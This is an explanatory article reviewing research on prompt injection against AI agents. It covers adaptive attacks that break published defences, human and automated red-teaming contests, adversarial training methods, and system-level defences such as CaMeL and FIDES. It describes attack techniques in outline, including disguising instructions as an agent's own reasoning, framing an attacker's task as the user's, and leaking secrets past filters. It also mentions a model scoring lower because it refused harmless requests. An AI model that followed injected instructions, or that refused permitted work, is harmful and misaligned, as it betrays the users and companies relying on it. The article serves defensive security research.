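Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness. The Gemini results fit that conclusion, but Spotlighting cut the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger attack budget would also break GPT-5 Mini most of the time, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. They ran one search per case and report that results vary a lot between runs, so some of the differences in the table may be due to chance.

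### People against the search program

Nasr and colleagues tested human attackers in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each of the 40 challenges used a pair of tasks from AgentDojo. Participants wrote a text to plant in the agent's data and watched the agent's actions live. They did not know which challenges had a defence. Shorter texts earned more points, which encouraged participants to keep improving attacks that already worked.

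Participants beat every challenge. They broke all 29 of the cases that the search program also attempted, while the program broke 69%. But this compares one run of the program with up to several hundred people, and a case counted as broken if any one of them succeeded. Only three participants tried all 29 cases. The best broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

Success rates per submission were often low, but they are hard to interpret. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, MELON cut the share of submissions that worked from 11.1% to 0.4%, so it seems to have stopped many attacks, though someone eventually got past it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, 23.8% of submissions worked with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it. A filter that blocks text shouldn't help an attacker, so the difference more likely reflects who attempted each challenge and how hard they tried.

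The contest matters for the third test of maturity, which is whether the field has a strong standard attack. PGD came close to being one for image classifiers. The search program doesn't come close, because it missed about three in ten cases that people could break, so a defence that survives it may still fail against a human attacker.

### What the results leave open

The twelve results can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's way of testing, so the benchmarks and definitions of success differ. They also studied each defence mostly in isolation, while a company would normally use several together. They did pair the added defences with Meta-SecAlign, and the search still beat PIGuard in 64% of cases and Model Armor in 82%. They also report getting past combinations of filters. None of these tests covers a company that also limits what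 the agent can do or requires a person to approve outgoing mail. Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any outside text, because in most of their cases a planted instruction could not have changed the plan.

The attacker in these tests has no set limit on computing power, although in practice each search stopped at 800 queries. The attacker can practise on the exact case it will attack, and the search received each filter's confidence score after every attempt. Such access is realistic when anybody can download the filter, but less realistic when a stranger emails a company's assistant and never sees its reply.

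Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Anthropic makes this objection about its own adaptive tests in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the company's published report on the model's tests. This is a fair argument about how often attacks will succeed in practice, but it doesn't justify the original claims. The inventors presented near-zero attack success rates from static tests as evidence that their defences worked, which static tests can't show.

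Two other studies found similar results. Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already bypassed eight defences for agents in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025), with success rates above 50% against each. Jain, Hartmann and Li tested newer models in *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), using their own benchmark, presented at the machine learning conference ICML. In its 21 scenarios, one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds and adjusts its approach after each reply. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time in the first round, and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time within 15 rounds.

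Some of that increase may come from repetition. Fifteen independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once about 14% of the time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adapting. The target also has no memory of earlier rounds, so it can't detect repeated attempts.

Jain and colleagues have stronger evidence on how much a result depends on the choice of attacker and scenario. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone. Attackers succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Claude and only 7% against GPT-5.4. A company whose agent does that job would therefore learn little about its risk from the overall rate.

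### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, succeeded much more often when attackers had more attempts. For Anthropic's system card, the security company Gray Swan tested the model with attacks that expert red-teamers had devised in an online arena, choosing ones that had worked on several models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Rival models did worse, with rates as high as 92%.

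*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) attributes these figures to tests of coding agents. That appears to be a mistake, since Anthropic reports only 10.0% to 17.5% for the model's coding tests after 200 attempts. The figures are for one, ten and a hundred attempts, which matches Gray Swan's more general benchmark. One version of that benchmark includes only hidden injections, and another adds jailbreaks and direct attacks by users, so the figures may cover more than prompt injection.

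If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the formula from earlier would give:

1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰ ≈ 38%

1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

The measured rates, 33.6% and 63.0%, are lower, probably because some cases are much harder to break than others. Suppose that 37% of cases never break and that each attempt on the other 63% has a 7.5% chance of success. The average success rate for one attempt is still 4.7%. Ten attempts break about 34% of all cases. A hundred break nearly all of the vulnerable cases and none of the rest, or about 63% of the total. Other mixtures would also fit the three figures, and the real cases surely don't divide so neatly. But any variation between cases makes the result lower than the simple formula predicts, because further attempts are wasted on cases that are already broken or that hardly ever break.

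The results for Claude Opus 5 show the same clustering. In one test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its screen. Anthropic reports that 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, or about 15. All of them were in one scenario, whereas 15 successes spread at random would have broken about nine. In 40 coding scenarios, the success rate was almost the same, at 0.56%, but the attacker broke 13 of the scenarios at least once. Someone who saw only the two percentages would think the model equally safe in both settings.

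A safeguard can also lower the success rate of single attempts without stopping a persistent attacker. In a test of computer use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that extra safeguards cut the success rate of a single attempt from 14.2% to 9.1%. After 200 attempts, the rate was 92.9% with the safeguards and 85.7% without them. The safeguards probably didn't make the model more vulnerable, because these percentages are consistent with a test of only 14 scenarios, in which case the difference would be a single scenario.

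Even the figure for a hundred attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 is not an upper limit. Gray Swan drew the attempts from an existing collection, and Anthropic says that determined attackers who could target the model's particular weaknesses would probably do better. Attacks labelled "adaptive" may also not be fully adapted to the model being tested. In the coding test of Claude Opus 5, the attacker had practised on the same scenarios but against earlier models.

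An attacker can spread repeated attempts across many victims, by sending the same email to 1,000 companies or putting an injection on a web page that thousands of agents will read. At an average success rate of 4.7%, 1,000 attempts would produce 47 successes on average, whether or not the attempts were independent.

Later models resist attacks much better, and Anthropic has stopped using Gray Swan's benchmark because its own models were scoring close to the maximum. But buyers often can't compare how well different developers' models resist attacks. VentureBeat reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had published by spring 2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how attack success rates rise with the number of attempts.

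## How far can training make a model resist injected instructions?

Nasr and colleagues broke all three of the defences they tested that train the model itself, each of which used attacks prepared in advance. In 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and at OpenAI trained models against attackers that adapted during training, and the resulting models resist injections much better. Google DeepMind then built a stronger attacker, which beat six of the seven models tested in at least 90% of scenarios.

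### Message roles

A chat product sends its language model a series of messages, each with a role. The system or developer message comes from the company that built the product, the user message comes from the person typing, and a tool message carries whatever the agent has fetched, such as an email. The software joins these messages into one long text with special markers between them. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that these markers are all that separate a stranger's email from the user's request. Well-written software stops outsiders from inserting a real marker, but they can still write text that looks like one.

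The model therefore has to learn what the roles mean. OpenAI's approach, called the instruction hierarchy, ranks the roles from system messages at the top to tool messages at the bottom, and trains the model to obey the higher-ranked message when two conflict. An email assistant trained this way should read a stranger's instructions in an email as part of its text and never obey them. OpenAI still describes resistance to injected instructions as "a hard, open problem".

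A group centred on Berkeley has openly developed a similar approach. Its StruQ method, one of the three that Nasr and colleagues broke, gave untrusted data its own message type. SecAlign, and then Meta-SecAlign, added training on preferences. To make a training example, the researchers take a user's instruction with some accompanying data and plant a second instruction in the data. The undefended model writes a good response from the original input, without the planted instruction, and a bad response from the planted instruction alone. Training makes the good response more likely and the bad one less likely, and nobody has to label anything by hand.

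### One change to the loss

Meta-SecAlign trains with a loss called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let *a* be the attacked input, *c* the same input without the attack, *g* the good response and *b* the bad one. The model in training gives a response the probability *π*, and the undefended model, which stays fixed, gives it the probability *π*₀. The DPO loss is

−log σ( *β* · log[ *π*(*g* | *a*) / *π*₀(*g* | *a*) ] − *β* · log[ *π*(*b* | *a*) / *π*₀(*b* | *a*) ] )

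The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *β* is a constant, here 0.1. The expression inside σ is the margin, which measures how much more strongly the new model favors the good response than the undefended model does. As the margin grows, the loss shrinks and training changes the weights less.

DPO compares the new model with the old one, which is meant to keep the new model from changing so much that it becomes less useful. But when an input contains an attack, the old model often obeys the attacker. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *SecPO* that DPO therefore keeps the new model close to the behaviour that training should remove.

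They asked what an ideal model would do. It would answer an attacked input exactly as the undefended model answers the clean one. No such model exists, but during training its answers are easy to predict, because the researchers planted the injection themselves and still have the clean input. The SecPO loss uses that input for the comparison:

−log σ( *β* · log[ *π*(*g* | *a*) / *π*₀(*g* | **c**) ] − *β* · log[ *π*(*b* | *a*) / *π*₀(*b* | **c**) ] )

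Only the two letters in bold have changed. Suppose that on the attacked input, the undefended model's log-probability is 20 higher for the bad response than for the good one. On the clean input, which doesn't ask for the bad response, it is 30 higher for the good one. Partway through training, the new model rates the two responses as equally likely on the attacked input. DPO then gives a margin of 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the push falls to σ(−2), or about 12% of its maximum, even though the model is still as likely to obey the attacker as the user. SecPO gives a margin of 0.1 × (−30) = −3, so the push is σ(3), or about 95%.

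For any single example, the DPO and SecPO losses push the weights in the same direction, but SecPO pushes harder on the examples where the injection most influenced the undefended model. In one comparison on the same data, DPO lowered the log-probability of the bad responses to about −400 and SecPO to about −700.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, minimising this loss gives the best balance between secure answers and closeness to the ideal model. They acknowledge that their training pairs may not meet one of the proof's assumptions. The proof concerns the training objective, so it doesn't guarantee that the finished model will resist any particular attack.

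### Training against an attacker that adapts

Meta-SecAlign's other weakness was that it learned from simple, fixed injections. Chen and colleagues replaced these with a search for new ones at every step of training, as Mądry and colleagues had done for images. For each example, an attacking model proposes eight candidate injections. The model being trained answers each one, and a judge model scores how closely the answer follows the injection, from 1 to 10. The attacking model uses the scores and the judge's suggestions to propose eight more. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the program keeps the best injection and trains the model to resist it.

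This took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. The team saved the injections and reused them to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, without a new search.

They then tested both models with attacks not used in training. In the table, the genetic search is the search program that Nasr and colleagues used, with up to 800 attempts per case. The trained attacker is a small language model that learns to break one target and then gets ten attempts per case. The test cases are ordinary text tasks with an extra instruction hidden in the data.

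| Training method | Llama, genetic search | Llama, trained attacker | Qwen, genetic search | Qwen, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.7% | 100% | 98.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 89.1% | 95.1% | 93.7% | 94.0% |
| DPO with stronger injections | 29.2% | 23.5% | 60.9% | 6.5% |
| SecPO with stronger injections | 12.3% | 7.0% | 13.3% | 1.8% |

Both changes help, and the new loss helps most for Qwen under the genetic search, perhaps because Qwen was trained on injections that the search had fitted to a different model.

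On AgentDojo, the genetic search broke the SecPO version of Qwen in 8.8% of cases within 800 attempts, compared with 78.8% for a Meta-SecAlign version of the same model and 81.3% for the undefended model. SecPO's training data contained no examples of agents using tools, so the model's resistance generalized beyond its training examples.

The training did not make the model noticeably less useful. After training, it completed 90.7% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, up from 89.7%. It also doesn't seem to have become safer by ignoring everything in outside data. On AgentDyn, a benchmark where the agent must act on what it reads, it completed 71.7% of tasks both before and after training. In one task, the agent had to look up the rating of some shoes the user had bought and order a better pair if the rating was below 4.0.

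Chen and colleagues found a different trade-off in a commercial model, Claude Opus 5, which completed 70.0% of the AgentDyn tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5. The researchers attribute much of Claude's lower score to refusals of harmless requests.

### How much the 8.8% can bear

The AgentDojo test has only 80 cases, so 8.8% means seven successful attacks. If the cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 17%. The same search succeeded against GPT-5.5 in nine cases (11.3%), which is too close to seven to show which model is safer.

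The attacker was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model that Chen and colleagues kept so that they could compare their results with those of Nasr and colleagues. An attacker could now use a much stronger model. Chen and colleagues trained and tested Qwen with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and left reasoning models to later work. The AgentDojo runs repeated the user's request after the outside text, an extra defence that Nasr and colleagues had found weak by itself. The method also assumes that the software can label every piece of text as trusted or untrusted. This is usually easy for the email assistant, but a company might want it to obey some emails, such as those from the user's manager.

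Most of the injections that still work present the attacker's task as part of the user's. In one case, the user asked the agent to repair a programming environment, and a file in the project listed writing unrelated, insecure code as a required step. The agent wrote the code and also finished the repair. In a larger benchmark of 1,838 cases, attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time. In more than half of the successful attacks, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might have no reason to suspect anything.

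Another method from the same group shows how much a result can depend on the choice of attack. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, start from the observation that a model often answers the user and then adds what the attacker wanted. DPO gives that whole response a single grade. SecOPD instead has the new model respond to the attacked input, and has the undefended model, which sees only the clean input, grade each piece of a word. The grade for piece *z* is

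log *π*₀(*z* | clean input, response so far) − log *π*(*z* | attacked input, response so far)

SecOPD training gives high scores to parts of a response that fit the user's task and low scores to sentences that appear only because of the injection. On Qwen3.6-27B, the trained attacker succeeded 9.0% of the time against SecOPD, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. Chen and colleagues later ran the 800-attempt genetic search against the SecOPD model, and it succeeded 86.7% of the time. When they retrained the model with their own saved injections, the rate fell to 34.4%. A defence that resists one adaptive attack can therefore still fail against another.

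### A public contest against commercial models

Most commercial developers don't publish their training methods, so outsiders can judge those methods only by attacking the finished models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest run by Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a code comment, and could see the rest of the conversation. They usually had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its reply to the user.

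They broke every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of its 37 scenarios. For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

Dziemian and colleagues then tried a sample of the successful attacks on the other models. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time elsewhere, but none that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. With small changes, one template, which told the agent that it was in a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded almost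 twice as often against Gemini. The training method seems to matter more than general ability.

### OpenAI's GPT-Red

OpenAI has used adversarial training on a much larger scale than the Berkeley group. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that took about as much computing power to train as the final training stage of one of the company's recent GPT-5 models.

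GPT-Red learned to attack through self-play, in which it and its defenders train against each other. The training program picks an ordinary task, such as searching the web, a place that an outsider could realistically control, such as the text of one page, and a goal for GPT-Red, such as getting the agent to upload private data. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on a defender, reads the result and revises the attack. It earns a reward if the final attack works and stays within the rules. The defender earns a reward for resisting and for finishing the user's task. The attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks when it faced only one defender, so OpenAI trained it against many.

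One attack that GPT-Red found makes a search result look like the agent's private reasoning, so that the agent treats the attacker's instruction as a conclusion it has already reached. Participants in the Gray Swan contest used the same idea, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. OpenAI tested this kind of attack in direct injections, which arrive in the user's message. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of the attacks, while GPT-5.6, which was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%.

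OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in a copy of the contest, compared with 13% for people. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also got a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

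How secure GPT-5.6 looks depends on the test. It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. In the copy of the contest, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded. On the strongest attacks and the unfamiliar kinds of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved". OpenAI sensibly keeps GPT-Red private so that criminals can't use it, but this also means nobody outside the company can repeat these tests.

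### Scores near the ceiling

Newer models resist almost all the attacks from the Gray Swan contest. When OpenAI replayed a set of them against GPT-5.6, none worked. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) cites a success rate below 1% against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon.

These replays are static tests, since people wrote the attacks in 2025 for older models. Most of the saved attacks had broken the weaker models in the contest, and such attacks rarely worked on the stronger ones even then. Only 44 of the 2,679 had broken Claude Opus 4.5. A score below 1% still shows that a model resists known attacks, which is useful because many real attackers will copy what they find online.

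The developers' adaptive tests are less reassuring. In the coding tests of Claude Opus 5 described earlier, few single attempts succeeded, but the attacker broke about a third of the scenarios. OpenAI's figure of under 4% is also a rate per attempt, so the share of scenarios that GPT-Red could eventually break is probably higher. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use different scenarios and attackers, so their published scores can't be ranked. The genetic search on AgentDojo allows a fairer comparison, though only for older models. Chen and colleagues found that it broke GPT-5.5 in 11.3% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 90.0%.

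### Google DeepMind's agent swarm

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built their attacker to find out whether the high scores meant the problem was solved. It consists of 16 agents in eight teams of two. Each team starts with a different strategy from a collection of methods that had worked against an older Gemini model. The agents write injections, see how the target responds, post notes for one another and look up the best attempts so far. Each agent can test 20 injections, for a total of 320 attempts per scenario.

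In each of the 100 scenarios, a user asks for something that takes several steps, such as booking a tutoring session, and the attacker controls part of the last tool result. The attack succeeds if the target then makes a particular unrelated tool call, such as recording a blood pressure reading in a health app. A program checks the name of the tool and the details of the call, so the test needs no judge model.

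The table shows the share of scenarios in which every attempt failed.

| Target | 150 attempts by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 attempts by Gemini 4 Argon | Up to 320 attempts by Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
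| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Every target did worse when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon rather than Gemini 3.8 Flash. If Kurakin and colleagues had stopped at 150 attempts by Gemini 3.8 Flash, they would have given Gemini 4 Argon a perfect score as a target. As an attacker, Gemini 4 Argon moved its agents to a promising strategy faster and was better at making the unrelated tool call look necessary for the user's task. The attacks that still work against SecPO rely on the same deception.

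Hofer and colleagues similarly found that stronger attacking models wrote more effective injections on AgentDojo, although safety-trained models sometimes refused to write them. A search guided by a language model succeeded 45.2% of the time against a small Qwen model, compared with 24.1% for a gradient attack with access to the weights. Attackers therefore benefit directly from general progress in language models, which was not true of projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks in image research.

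The swarm could probably succeed even more often, because its collection of strategies stayed fixed in most of the tests. When Kurakin and colleagues had it start with no strategies and add each one that worked, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attack in only 5% of scenarios after 150 attempts by Gemini 4 Argon, down from 34% with the fixed collection.

### Reasons for caution about the swarm results

Kurakin and colleagues deliberately chose harmless tool calls for the swarm test, because they wanted to measure whether a model keeps to its user's instructions, not whether it recognises danger. A model that would refuse to send a stranger the company's invoices might still follow an injected instruction to record a blood pressure reading. They add that an attacker could combine harmless steps into a harmful result. For example, listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine,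 but together they amount to ransomware. The risk is real, but they tested only single calls, so the results don't show how often such a chain would succeed.

They also switched off the defences that Google puts around its models in the main test, where Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted only 1% of scenarios. In a smaller test on the same model, they left these defences on and used AgentDojo's harmful goals, and the swarm succeeded in 6 of 80 cases. But the attacker was weaker and had only 25 attempts per case, so the test can't show how much of the improvement came from Google's defences.

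Few criminals could run the strongest version of the swarm today, because it used Gemini 4 Argon without the safety classifiers that Google normally applies. Chen and colleagues report that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refuse to help write injections, while several open-weight models comply. When Kurakin and colleagues used open-weight models as attackers, Gemini 4 Argon resisted the attacks in at least 96% of scenarios after 150 attempts. Defenders will keep this advantage only while open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

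An attacker also needs a way to test injections on the target model. Hofer and colleagues found that injections developed on small open-weight models did not work on GPT-5, which fits the contest result that attacks on weak models rarely transfer to strong ones. But anyone can buy access to most commercial models, and a developer would have to notice these tests among millions of ordinary requests.

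Kurakin and colleagues did not test SecPO, so the best openly published training method has not been tested against the strongest published attack. SecPO might do much better than the open-weight models in the table, none of which were trained by SecPO's inventors. But its 8.8% figure came from a search run by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is older than every attacker in the swarm tests.

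## Can software around the model give guarantees that the model cannot?

Training makes a model less likely to obey a stranger's instructions, but even SecPO did not reduce the chance to zero. The model still receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one stream of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C traces the problem to this design, in which the model only predicts the next piece of text and does not separate instructions from data.

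System-level defences take this as given. They put ordinary software around the model to limit what it can do, whatever it decides.

### Why databases could solve the problem

Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because the database fixes the structure of the command before it receives the visitor's text. The text can't change that structure, so the defence doesn't have to recognise attacks. According to David C, SQL injection first appeared in the 1990s, peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites.

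Narisetty and colleagues point out that this fix depends on SQL's grammar, which lets a program separate commands from values. English has no such grammar. "Please send the March invoice to accounts" is an instruction when an employee types it to the assistant, but only content when it appears in an email she wants summarised. If she asks the assistant to deal with her manager's requests, the same sentence in an email from her manager is an instruction again.

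David C therefore prefers to think of a language model as a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting the damage they can do. One simple rule is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then lose access to the invoices and could no longer do much of what the employee bought it for.

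### Three ideas from computer security

More precise limits come from ideas that computer security researchers developed in the 1970s.

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the permissions its task requires. If the employee asks for a summary of her mail, the software can switch off the tool that sends messages. The model may still follow a planted instruction, but it cannot send the invoices outside the company.

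A reference monitor is a program that checks every action against a policy, or set of rules, before the action takes effect. It must be impossible to bypass, resistant to tampering and small enough for people to verify. With a monitor, the email assistant can only request that a message be sent, and the monitor sends it only if the policy allows it.

Information-flow control labels data with its origin and permitted readers, and keeps the labels attached when a program copies or combines the data. The labels can restrict what an agent's message contains, which a simple permission to send messages does not. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a prompt injection that makes an agent with permission to send email leak private data in a plausible message.

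### CaMeL and the email assistant

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, combines these ideas. It builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, in which the software developer Simon Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant's work between a planning model, which can use tools but never sees outside text, and a reading model, which sees outside text but has no tools.

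Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the newer system with an email task. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to find Bob's address in her last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. The planning model sees only this request, and writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. It might look like this:

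```
message = fetch_latest_email()
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", message)
send_email(address, "Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program one line at a time.

1. It fetches the email and stores it as `message`, with a label recording that the text came from outside. The planning model never sees the text.
2. It passes the message to the reading model, which has to reply in the form of an email address. The interpreter stores the reply as `address`. Because the address came from the message, it gets the same label.
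3. Before sending anything, it checks the policy for `send_email`, which requires a trusted recipient. If Bob's address is one that the employee already trusts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter can ask her to approve it.

Suppose the email is from a stranger and contains an instruction to forward last month's invoices. The instruction may completely fool the reading model, but that model has no tool for sending mail, and no line of the program fetches invoices. The stranger can change only the value of `address`.

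That change could still do harm. The CaMeL paper points out that under Willison's original design, the reading model could be tricked into returning the attacker's address, and the assistant would send the message there. This hardly matters for a reminder, but it would if Bob were expecting a confidential document. CaMeL's labels and policies are meant to prevent this.

Willison likes that CaMeL doesn't use one AI system to police another. He argues that a filter that catches 99% of injections would be a failure in application security, because attackers look for the other 1%.

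The protection makes the agent somewhat less useful and requires a lot more computing. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests by CaMeL's inventors on AgentDojo, using OpenAI's o3 model. The agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, and no injection covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output. The drop in completed tasks can be larger with other models. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced the number of completed tasks more than any other defence.

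CaMeL's inventors also found that it can leak information through side channels, which reveal data indirectly. Suppose a program fetches an outside web page once for every unread message from the employee's bank. None of the requests contains private text, but the owner of the page can count them to learn how many unread messages there are. The inventors demonstrated a leak of this general kind, and another in which an attacker deliberately triggers an error. Whether the program then stops or continues reveals something about the private data.

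### FIDES and Progent

CaMeL plans the whole task before reading any outside text. FIDES, a system from Microsoft, lets the model choose its next step as it goes along. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how it labels each piece of data with the people who may read it and the people who could have written it. When the agent combines two documents, *x* and *y*, the labels combine as well:

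readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

writers(*x* and *y*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. The summary's list of writers includes everyone who could write to either document, because any of them could have influenced the summary.

Before each tool call, FIDES can check that no action with real consequences depends on untrusted text and that information goes only to people allowed to read it. The first check is meant to stop injections, and the second limits the damage if one succeeds.

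These rules could quickly leave an agent unable to act. Nobody can tell which parts of its input a language model used, so the output has to carry the labels of everything the model read. Once the model had read one email from a stranger, every later action would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores the email in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without seeing its contents, or query an isolated model about them.

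The isolated model's answer is untrusted too, but FIDES can restrict its form. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction, so a policy may allow the agent to act on it. This is sensible for a question like "Does the email mention a deadline?", but if the question is "Is this invoice genuine?", a fraudster can succeed just by getting the model to answer yes.

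With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo and completed more tasks than a basic agent, 8% more with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. The protection comes from the policies rather than from hiding text in variables. When Costa and colleagues switched the policies off, practical injections worked against every design they tested, including FIDES.

Progent is easier to add to an existing agent, because it sits between the agent and its tools and doesn't change the rest of the system. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, Progent allows the agent only to search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to the user's own Slack account, so a language model proposes rules that allow the agent to read mail and post to Slack. After the agent looks up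 the account name, another update restricts posting to that account. When the agent tries to follow an instruction in one of the recent emails to forward the inbox to an outsider, Progent blocks the call because no rule allows the agent to send mail.

An injection might also fool the model that proposes the rules. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that reasons about logical conditions, to compare each new set of rules with the old one. Updates that only remove permissions take effect automatically, and any update that adds a permission needs approval. In AgentDojo, 6% of updates needed approval. Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the attack success rate there from 39.9% to 1.0%.

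### What the guarantee covers

All three systems offer a conditional guarantee. If the policy forbids an action, the labels are right, and every action passes through a working monitor, then nothing the model reads can cause that action. This guarantee holds however cleverly the attacker writes, and no trained model or filter can provide it.

But much of the harm an attacker can do involves no forbidden action. Suppose a stranger's email persuades the reading model to report that a supplier has changed its bank details. Without breaking the policy, the assistant shows the employee this false summary, and she makes the payment herself. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's inventors say they did not try to prevent this kind of harm. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies the same gap in Progent, which checks tool calls but not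 the text the user reads.

Labeling errors can also undo the guarantee. All these systems trust what the user types, so if the employee pastes a stranger's text into her request, the software will treat it as hers. Narisetty and colleagues add that the released version of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted.

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES guarantees a property called explicit secrecy, which covers data that the agent passes directly to a tool. The guarantee doesn't cover what an outsider could infer from the agent's choice of tools, their order, or timing. To rule out inference from the agent's choices, FIDES would have to forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something private.

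A rule also stops only what it describes. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a model's instructions and attacked it for up to 500 rounds. With a filter that blocked any reply containing text from those instructions, they recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks. But they counted a secret as leaked only if its exact text appeared in the reply, and the filter blocked all such replies. A reply that spelled the secret out letter by letter would have passed the filter and counted as safe. The researchers, some of whom work for a company that sells security testing, acknowledge this weakness.

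Some researchers are extending the guarantees to whole plans. CaMeL checks each action when it happens, so it has no natural way to require that an agent which opens a security incident also closes it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, convert CaMeL's program into a map of every state that it could reach. A model checker, which is a program that examines all the paths through such a map, then tests rules like this one:

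On every path, always: send_money ⇒ not (recipient untrusted or amount untrusted)

If any path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path and the planning model tries again before any tool runs. To keep the map finite, CaMeLoT assumes that a loop may stop or repeat at any point, so it rejects some plans that are safe.

### The case for distrusting the model

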